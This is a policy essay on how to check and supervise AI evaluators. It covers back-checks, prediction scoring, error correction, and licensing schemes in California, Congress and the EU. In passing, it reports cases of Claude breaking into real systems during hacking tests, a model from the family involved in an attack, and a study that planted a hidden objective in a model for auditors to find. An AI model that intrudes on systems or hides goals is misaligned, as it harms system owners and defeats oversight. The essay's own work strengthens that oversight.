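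Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private so that developers can't train their models on them. As a result, most of the mathematicians who might have spotted the errors never saw the problems. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, so one of the few outsiders able to check them was a company whose models the benchmark was meant to test.

Biological tests raise the same difficulty, and their questions could also help someone make a weapon. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares. A model that does much better on the shared ones may have seen them in training. SecureBio also puts a distinctive string of characters in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies, and it gives developers only overall scores so that they can't work on particular questions. These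 are good precautions against cheating, but they don't show that SecureBio's own answers are right.

The remedy is to pay a few specialists, bound by confidentiality, to answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the answer key. If errors are common, even a small sample would reveal them. If 42% of problems are faulty, the chance that a sample of ten contains none of them is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The main obstacle for FrontierMath would be finding people who can solve the problems.

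### Repeating part of the work

Back-checks, in which a second evaluator independently repeats part of an evaluation, can catch mistakes that don't show in the published figures. The first evaluator may have scored records of the model's behaviour wrongly, or made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities. As in Gujarat, someone other than the first evaluator should choose the sample at random, preferably only after the first evaluator has handed in its results.

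Rescoring a small sample takes little work and is likely to reveal frequent scoring errors. If an evaluator has wrongly scored 10% of its records, a checker who rescores 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰).

Results from rerunning the tests are harder to interpret, because AI models don't behave the same way each time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, and two competent evaluators run each task once. Their scores will differ by more than 10 percentage points about one time in seven by chance. Evaluators should therefore run each task several times (METR typically runs each eight times) and agree in advance how large a gap would need explaining. The second evaluator also needs the same tools and computing budget. Developers replace their models every few months, so contracts should require them to keep the tested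 version available for at least a year.

Small samples are likely to miss rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. It relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the agent missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for an outside check by METR.

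Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If each incident took up one record, a random sample of a million records would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

This second search was much more thorough, but Claude was still reviewing Claude's behaviour. Another developer's model would have been less likely to overlook the same things. Checkers could also plant fake incidents among the records and count how many the search finds. If it found 18 out of 20, it would probably miss about a tenth of such incidents. The test would not show how well the search finds kinds of incident that the checkers had not thought of.

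Back-checkers need to see the same secrets as the first evaluator, and developers are right to worry that each extra organisation gives hackers another target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A sensible compromise is for back-checkers to work on the developer's premises and see only the records in their sample.

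### What a sceptic could verify in METR's reviews

A second team can also check the reasoning that leads from the evidence to a verdict. METR already does this for Anthropic, which writes its own risk reports. In a trial of this system, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the danger from the company's models as very low. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

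METR's reviews have found real faults. In May 2026, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its small staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic's report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR published one review of the version it first received and another that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, so readers can see what difference the criticism made.

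In the autumn, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next report. In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) dealt with the danger that models might act against people's intentions. They questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low.

A sceptic can check much of METR's reasoning against Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which divides its argument into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has detected. Readers can compare METR's objections with the published version of each claim and decide whether it still follows that the risk is "low".

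Readers can't tell from METR's review whether Anthropic's claims are true. METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal report, before it received wider access, and called the review relatively lightweight. If Anthropic had misdescribed a test, METR would probably not have noticed. METR's agreement is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's account of the evidence, and calling it independent confirmation would be an overstatement.

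Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its own conclusions didn't change after the company commented. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they wouldn't need to if evaluators gave a third party a dated copy of each draft before sending it to the developer.

In November, METR examined the part about AI speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR had much more evidence this time, but outsiders could check much less of it. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), acknowledged that because most of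 METR's best evidence was redacted, the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work", but defended them on the grounds that the details could help other companies to go faster.

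Sceptics cannot settle whether METR's main finding is right using only the models that Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz points out that, from those models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument untenable, but a careful sceptic who disagreed with METR could not find out who was right until Anthropic released them.

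Besides Anthropic's management, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request an external review of the risk report. The Trust is an independent group that can elect some of the company's directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not requested a review in August and urges it to do so next time.

### Why similar evaluators add little

Hiring more evaluators can help catch mistakes. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a hazard and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

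Now suppose that 10% of hazards lie in a blind spot that all three share. Each evaluator misses all of those and one ninth of the rest. Each still misses 20% of hazards overall, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so on their individual records they look just as good as before. But the chance that all three miss a hazard is now:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

| Evaluators | All miss the hazard, independent errors | All miss the hazard, shared blind spot |
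|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When evaluators share a blind spot, almost all of the benefit of adding evaluators comes from the second one. A fourth with the same blind spot would hardly change the 10.1%, while a fourth who was no more accurate but whose mistakes were independent of the others' would cut it to about 2%.

Evaluators can share ordinary blind spots. The international network of government AI institutes, whose agreed practices appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, warns that safeguards may work differently in different languages. Three teams that tested a model only in English could all miss a safeguard that fails in Swahili. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Claude may be good at spotting weak arguments, but it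 is a questionable source for a second opinion on whether Claude is misaligned.

Agreement between similar evaluators can hide the hazards they both miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two evaluation teams could compare their lists in the same way to estimate the total number of hazards, including those both teams missed. Suppose there are 100 hazards, ten of which neither team can detect because they share a blind spot, and each team independently finds 80 of the other 90. On average, about 71 hazards will be on both lists. The estimated total is then 80 × 80 / 71, or about 90, which leaves out the ten that neither team could detect.

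Planting flaws in a model for evaluators to find is a better test, if people outside the evaluators' circle design the flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams investigate it without knowing what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. The result shows that deeper access can help. Evaluators could take tests like this regularly, but developers would have to keep the planted flaw secret until every team had finished.

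Dissent within a team can also reveal a blind spot, if the report records it. METR's November study acknowledged that the people who worked on it still disagreed, and attributed the estimate of a doubled pace to "most" of them. Readers would learn more from seeing each person's estimate, with a short explanation from anyone whose estimate was far from the rest. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, publishes its members' dissenting statements with its reports. AI evaluators may be unable to reveal the evidence behind a dissent, but they can nearly always publish the dissenter's numerical estimate, which others can later compare with what happened.

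### Scoring predictions

An evaluator's most important judgments, those about catastrophic risk, are the hardest to check, because a record without catastrophes is weak evidence that its risk estimates were right. If an evaluator clears 20 models, estimating that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe when the true chance is 1%, the probability that none of them causes one is still 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

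Warnings are hard to check for a different reason. If an evaluator warns that a model would help people attack hospitals' computers, and the developer responds with stronger safeguards, there may be no attacks. The warning will then look like a false alarm, even though it may have prevented them. If the developer never releases the model, nobody will find out whether the warning was right. Banks have a similar difficulty, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid their loans.

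Evaluators can still make predictions that events will soon settle, such as:

- how well the developer's next model will do on a named test
- whether a second team, given another month, will get a much higher score out of the same model
- whether outside researchers will break a model's safeguards within 30 days of release
- what share of planted misbehaviour the developer's monitoring will catch
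- how many serious incidents of a defined kind the developer will report in the next six months.

The Brier score is a standard way to score such predictions. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results, so a lower score is better. Suppose an evaluator gives an 80% chance that researchers will break the safeguards of each of ten models, and they break seven. The score is (7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.22. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Ten predictions are too few to separate skill from luck, so evaluators should start scoring their predictions well before anyone needs the results.

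Some informal evidence already exists. METR's original time horizon paper, of March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, horizons would have grown about 2.4 times in the following nine months. METR reported about sixfold growth, or nearly fivefold after the full 20% correction, although the paper had mentioned signs of a faster recent trend. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a research speedup from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times, with 1.3 still plausible.

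These errors all underestimated the pace of AI, so they count against the theory that METR's circle exaggerates it. They are only weak evidence, because METR measured the outcomes itself and Greenblatt now works there. An evaluator could also predict every test score correctly and still be quite wrong about whether a high-scoring model will hurt anyone. But people have little reason to trust an evaluator's ten-year forecasts if its six-month forecasts are repeatedly wrong.

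Many useful predictions are about models that the developer has not announced. Evaluators could seal these predictions and give them to a third party, who would open them when the model came out or after a fixed period.

### Corrections and codes of practice

Checks are of limited use if an evaluator can find an error and not disclose it. SecureBio promises to publish errata when it finds mistakes in its reports or changes its opinion. Promising to report changes of opinion is unusual, and it is valuable because a judgement about risk can become outdated without containing a mistake. SecureBio also promises a dated log of changes to its code, so it can't quietly relax its own rules.

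Governments have agreed on practices that would make errors easier to find, and in February 2026 the international network published points of consensus on automated tests. Under these, evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results, at least in principle. They should check the quality of their work even when money is short, for example by reading records of what the model did. They should also state how uncertain their results are, report each test separately, and put the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow.

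Following this advice would have helped in several of the cases above, but it is voluntary. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary. The network's members left open what information evaluators should share when openness could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, and they could not agree on how flexible standard report templates should be. Their list also has no rule about correcting published errors.

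A law or contract could require evaluators to correct significant errors. They should publish each correction within a fixed time, leave the old figures visible, and explain who found the error and how. They should also identify every verdict that relied on the faulty result and say whether it still holds. If the error is in a confidential passage, they can tell the public which conclusion it affects and give the details to the developer and any regulator entitled to see them.

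Funders and regulators shouldn't penalize an evaluator for the number of corrections it publishes, because the easiest way to avoid corrections is to stop looking for errors. A fairer measure would be the share of its errors that the evaluator found before anyone else did.

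## Licensing and supervising evaluators

A duty to correct errors has little force unless somebody can punish an evaluator that ignores it. Today only developers and donors can do that, by no longer inviting the evaluator or no longer funding it, and both may sometimes prefer to leave an error uncorrected.

No public body decides who counts as an auditor, and this gap became more awkward in December 2026. On 3 December the six companies that had signed the White House accord met officials and promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, so the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against.

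Governments could license private verifiers, leave supervision to an industry body, employ evaluators themselves, or set up a board that writes standards and inspects evaluators' work. Any of these supervisors could come to serve those it oversees, or a faction, instead of the public, a problem known as capture.

| Model | Who can discipline an evaluator | For what | Who might capture the supervisor |
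|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The agency that grants the licences | Missing the government's targets, bias, incompetence | Verifiers and developers who know more than the agency |
| Industry self-regulatory body | The body's own board | Breaking rules the industry has written | The largest developers |
| State agency that evaluates directly | The agency's managers, and the politicians above them | Poor work or misconduct, but perhaps also unwelcome findings | The government of the day |
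| Standards board that inspects auditors | The board | Breaking its standards for how to do the work | The firms it inspects, and whoever appoints its members |

### Licensed private verifiers

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the speed and technical staff to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules answer to nobody. Their alternative works as follows:

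1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, without prescribing how to achieve them.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and have to show that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but lets each company choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and monitors them.
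5. The government checks the results and suspends or removes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators decide only how to stay within that limit. This largely answers the objection that evaluators would become an unaccountable priesthood. Hadfield and Clark recognise that regulators might compete by being lenient, and they rely on the government to prevent it.

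The government can judge regulators most easily when outcomes are easy to count. If the self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will notice within months. They can't compare regulators by counting AI catastrophes, so for the most serious risks they would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. That takes the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

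Fathom sponsored a California bill, SB 813, that adapted the idea. The bill changed considerably across the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the spring 2025 version, a private organisation would have applied to the state's Attorney General with a plan for limiting dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. If approved, it could certify models for three years, and would withdraw the certificate from any model that stopped meeting its requirements. Developers would have joined voluntarily in return for legal protection. At first, a certificate would have given them a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened that protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could disprove in court.

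This protection would have given private verifiers power over people who had never dealt with them, since someone hurt by an AI model might have lost a lawsuit because a verifier had approved the model. Legislators were right to drop it. Under the act they passed, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. The act also states that it does not require anyone to hire a verifier. Developers are therefore neither compelled to use verifiers, as in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, nor rewarded for using them, as in Fathom's original one, and have little reason to do so beyond their reputation.

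### An industry self-regulatory body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an oversight body for frontier AI modelled on financial self-regulation. The main American example is FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and can overturn the penalties.

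A self-regulatory body for AI would require every frontier developer to join and pay fees. It would write the testing rules and employ or approve the evaluators, and a government agency would review its decisions. The body could pay its staff more than the civil service does and change its rules faster than a legislature could. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss rules that their own engineers had helped to write.

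But evaluators would then answer to an organisation that belongs to the companies they evaluate. FINRA reduces this problem by giving people from outside the industry more board seats than industry members. It also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget or politics. An AI body might have only six. If Google paid a sixth of the costs and supplied some of the few people who understood the tests, the board would hesitate to back an evaluator against Google.

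FINRA's record is mixed despite its advantages. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage several times without uncovering the largest investment fraud in American history. Madoff had served on the predecessor's board. FINRA made the fair point that he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction, but an AI body with a narrow remit could miss misconduct for the same reason.

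Evaluators could instead regulate themselves, and the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard is a start. American accountants did this until 2002. Large accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years, under a board funded by the profession. Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report, published in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. The reviewers had plenty of expertise, but each firm knew that a competitor would soon review it, so none had much reason to be harsh.

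### What the audit regulator can and cannot do

Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation with public powers. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. The PCAOB writes standards for audits of listed companies, registers and inspects the firms that carry them out, and can fine or bar those firms.

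Every year, inspectors review each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies. They review other firms at least once every three years. They choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the auditors' working papers, question the team, and examine how the firm trains, pays and supervises its staff. They mainly check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinion, and don't redo the whole audit.

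Inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures don't mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they overstate the rate across all audits if inspectors picked riskier ones. But before 2002 the public had no comparable figures.

Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. For years, some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit accounting firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux compared those firms with foreign firms that the inspectors could visit (*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, 2016). The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive or had weak financial controls. Clients dislike these warnings, so the threat of inspection seems to have made auditors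 more willing to upset them.

The PCAOB has also failed in ways that matter for AI:

- **Its own staff leaked.** Between 2015 and 2017, people who had left the PCAOB for the accounting firm KPMG, or hoped to, gave KPMG lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff went back over those audits to improve the files. The firm paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges.
- **Bad auditors stayed in business.** In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers for what it called "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 filings. PCAOB inspectors had already found serious faults in the firm's work, but it had kept its registration and its clients.
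- **Good paperwork did not prevent disasters.** KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed in March 2023. An audit of accounts does not promise that a bank will survive, but many people read it that way.

An inspection board for AI would have similar limits. It could check whether METR tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, followed its own scoring rules, or changed a conclusion after the developer commented on a draft, but it could not certify that METR's judgement of a catastrophic risk was right. The board would need to see everything METR saw, including passages the developer had redacted from the public report.

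Such a board would need standards to inspect against, and few exist for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend, and that people disagree about the key risks. If the board wrote detailed standards now, it might impose one group's assumptions on everyone and give legal force to the ideological authority that critics see in METR. It would be safer to start with rules about conduct, such as keeping records, reporting every result and correcting errors, and to leave the choice of tests open for a few years.

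The board should also inspect a much larger share of the work than the PCAOB does. Suppose an evaluator can save an amount G by skimping, inspectors review a share q of its evaluations, and they notice skimping in a share d of those they review. A fine F removes the temptation only if the expected fine exceeds the saving, which means:

F > G / (q × d)

If an evaluator can save $1 million by skimping on an evaluation, and inspectors review one evaluation in ten and detect skimping half the time when they do, the fine has to exceed $20 million to deter it. Few evaluators could pay that. If inspectors review half of the evaluations and detect skimping 80% of the time, the fine only has to exceed $2.5 million. An AI board could review that share because frontier developers release few models, whereas accounting regulators can't inspect half of all audits because there are thousands.

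An evaluator would fear losing its licence more than a fine, but the supervisor may hesitate to revoke it because there are so few evaluators and a mistake may be impossible to undo. Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002 for its conduct over Enron, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A supervisor needs milder penalties that it is willing to use, such as barring individuals, stopping an evaluator from taking new clients, or making it pay for a second team to redo its last report.

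### State agencies that do the evaluating

A government that tests models itself has no private evaluators to supervise. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed government testing for the United States. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit models above a certain level of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

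Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that in November New York became the first American state to set up its own testing programme. More than 80 scientists will contribute to a centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. But the centre can study only what developers disclose publicly, so it can't examine an unreleased model or the records of an incident. Although it has public authority, it lacks the access that METR got by private agreement.

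A state agency that evaluates AI needs outside checks at least as much as a private evaluator does. Voters in principle have more control over the agency because they can replace the politicians in charge of it, but a dispute about how it scored a hacking test will hardly ever decide an election. Its findings may also reflect badly on the policies of the people who can discipline its staff. A duty to publish its methods would be a good start.

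### California's two statutes

California has gone furthest in writing rules for evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 and Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. SB 813 passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Almost any person or firm can register by supplying information about itself and its methods (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state does not test applicants' ability before registering them, but they must then follow rules on independence and competence.

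Anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the auditor may not punish employees who do so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It first has to explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. The agency has to pass complaints about accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Different bodies could therefore handle the same offence, depending on whether an accounting firm or a research nonprofit committed it.

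SB 813 adds a higher tier. By 2028 the agency has to publish criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Universities and nonprofits can apply as well as companies. The agency must consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which have to take account of six kinds of failing:

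- departing from appropriate standards
- misrepresenting something important in an application, report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Most of these are good grounds because an outsider can check them, but doubt about an evaluator's "objectivity" is the exception. An official who disliked effective altruism could cite an evaluator's membership of the movement, and one who disliked the industry could cite a past job at Google. The agency should define a lack of objectivity by conduct, such as hiding a result, before it receives its first application.

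The agency will also have to decide what counts as independence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR the model access, worth about $400,000, that it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. SB 813 lets an evaluator accept payment at market rates if the amount does not depend on the results, but has no specific rule about such gifts.

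Developers will have a say in this process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have created a seven-member commission, with two members from businesses that build or use AI. Legislators dropped the commission and gave its work to the agency, but the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. Both groups are sensible to consult, but they are also the two that critics most suspect of capturing evaluation. The agency can invite others, and it would be wise to include security engineers and auditors from older industries who have no stake in either group.

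### The California expert group's report

Newsom also ordered state agencies to put both statutes into effect sooner, and he convened four experts to recommend further changes. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with their advice, and the governor announced it on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report calls for the state to set standards for AI companies, with compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

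Under the recommendations, the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This plan is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme than SB 813 is, because developers would have to take part. Hadfield was one of the four experts.

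CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state should consider assigning evaluators itself instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assigning evaluators would address that pressure, which licensing alone does not.

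A less promising idea is to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. If evaluation were voluntary, the surcharge would discourage it. If evaluation were compulsory, the state would earn more when evaluations cost more, and a supervisor should not have a financial interest in the market it supervises.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on a power to shut down dangerous models.

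### Congress and the European Union

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both of the main federal proposals. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would require third-party audits of frontier developers and override some state AI laws, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, and the Fortune article that praised it describes the auditors as licensed private verifiers.

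The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027. The Democrats' large victory in the November elections may help a successor bill. But Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, warns in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats.

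California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to the law. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets the government check their claims. Laws of this kind create work for evaluators but do not settle who supervises them.

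The European Union leaves even more to developers. Companies can sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The evaluators must have expertise in the danger concerned and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. There is no licence or register, so the developer decides who qualifies. There is also no procedure for removing a bad evaluator.

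The code excuses a developer from outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked early for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is risky in such a small field, because a developer that offered poor access and a tight deadline might attract no applicants. The European Commission can question how a developer applied the code and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it does not have to accept the developer's choice.

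### When the government has a doctrine of its own

Supporters of licensing usually worry that the industry will capture the supervisor. The government may be just as dangerous, because if it can decide which evaluators are acceptable, it can reject those whose opinions it dislikes.

Private accreditors judge whether American universities are good enough, and students can use federal loans and grants only at universities whose accreditor is recognised by the Department of Education. Some accreditors required universities to promote diversity. Conservatives complained that unelected bodies were imposing contested values through a technical process. Critics make much the same complaint about METR. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to hold accreditors to account for such requirements, and to consider withdrawing recognition from them. His opponents replied that the government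 was now imposing its own values through the same process. Both complaints had some merit, and both arose because so much federal student aid depended on recognition.

Governments could easily use licensing to exclude AI evaluators for their views or affiliations. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes the attacks on evaluators with ties to effective altruism. One administration could refuse licences to anyone with such ties, and the next could refuse them to anyone who had called the risks of AI exaggerated.

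When review is secret, outsiders cannot tell which doctrine the government is applying. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. They finished it by their deadline of 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but did not publish it. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller companies and those that publish their models openly were mostly left out.

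On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accept that some parts may need to stay secret for national security reasons. But they argue that the government must disclose its standards, its requirements and how the process works, because it could use the process to deny the public access to a model. They add that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress can't legislate sensibly without seeing the rules.

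The letter is persuasive, particularly since the White House had already held back two models that summer. If the standard is secret, developers can't show that officials misapplied it when delaying their model or waived it for a favored competitor. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, has sued to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it.

California is more open, but it is not neutral either. Newsom, whose agency would grant the licences, is widely expected to run for president. In the week Newsom released the recommendations, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what he called a wider "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit may well be justified, but if licensed evaluators must give the state their unredacted findings, developers will see them as investigators for a future lawsuit and tell them as little as possible. A statute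 should specify which officials may read the findings and how they may use them.

Two rules would limit the damage that a hostile government could do. First, the agency should base licensing decisions on an evaluator's conduct and never on its beliefs, and publish its reasons whenever it refuses or removes a licence. Second, evaluators should need a licence only for evaluations that the law requires. AB 1405 is a good example, since its register covers audits of compliance with state law and seems to leave researchers free to test a model and publish their findings. Under this rule, an evaluator that loses its licence for political reasons could still tell the public that the official verdict is wrong.

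### Several supervisors with different masters

If a board supervises the evaluators, somebody has to supervise the board. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, and Congress and the courts supervise the SEC. Adding another body at the top would not remove the need for supervision, because that body could fail too, and it would have more power than any below it. The PCAOB's history also shows how vulnerable a supervisor can be to the bodies above it. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, soon after a change of president, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, although the provision did not survive in the Senate.

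It is better to have several bodies that can check each other and that depend on different people for their money and appointments. For AI evaluators, the work could be divided in this way:

- A state agency grants and removes licences, but does not choose who evaluates which model.
- A separate body assigns evaluators and pays them from a levy, but cannot remove a licence.
- An inspection board repeats a sample of the evaluations and reports to the legislature.
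- Evaluators may publicly criticise all of these bodies, and the courts can hear a complaint from one that has lost its licence.

Suppose a governor wants a popular company's model released and hints to the licensing agency that a harsh evaluator should lose its licence. The agency could comply, but the assigning body might already have sent a second evaluator, and the inspection board could show whether the first had done its work properly. Checks can also come from unexpected sources. The leak of PCAOB inspection lists came to light because someone inside KPMG reported it, even though the firm was benefiting from the leak.

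Three bodies are slower and more expensive than one, and each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. Each therefore needs a duty it can't pass on, such as a deadline for the inspection board to repeat a test. Small jurisdictions could not staff all three, and might do better to recognise evaluators that a larger jurisdiction has licensed.

A more serious problem is that separate bodies can hire the same people. *Trust but Verify* has 13 writers. By the time it came out, one of them, Tino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic, two to Coefficient Giving, and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which the state consulted on its November report. One of the guide's advisers had joined OpenAI. Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and welcomed the state's recommendations on the company's behalf. Nothing suggests that any of them behaved badly, and governments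 need people who understand AI. But a developer, a funder and a public body that recruit from one small circle will check each other less well than they appear to on paper. Legislators could require some members of each body to come from outside the field, for example from accident investigation or drug regulation, and could bar anyone from moving directly between two bodies that check each other.

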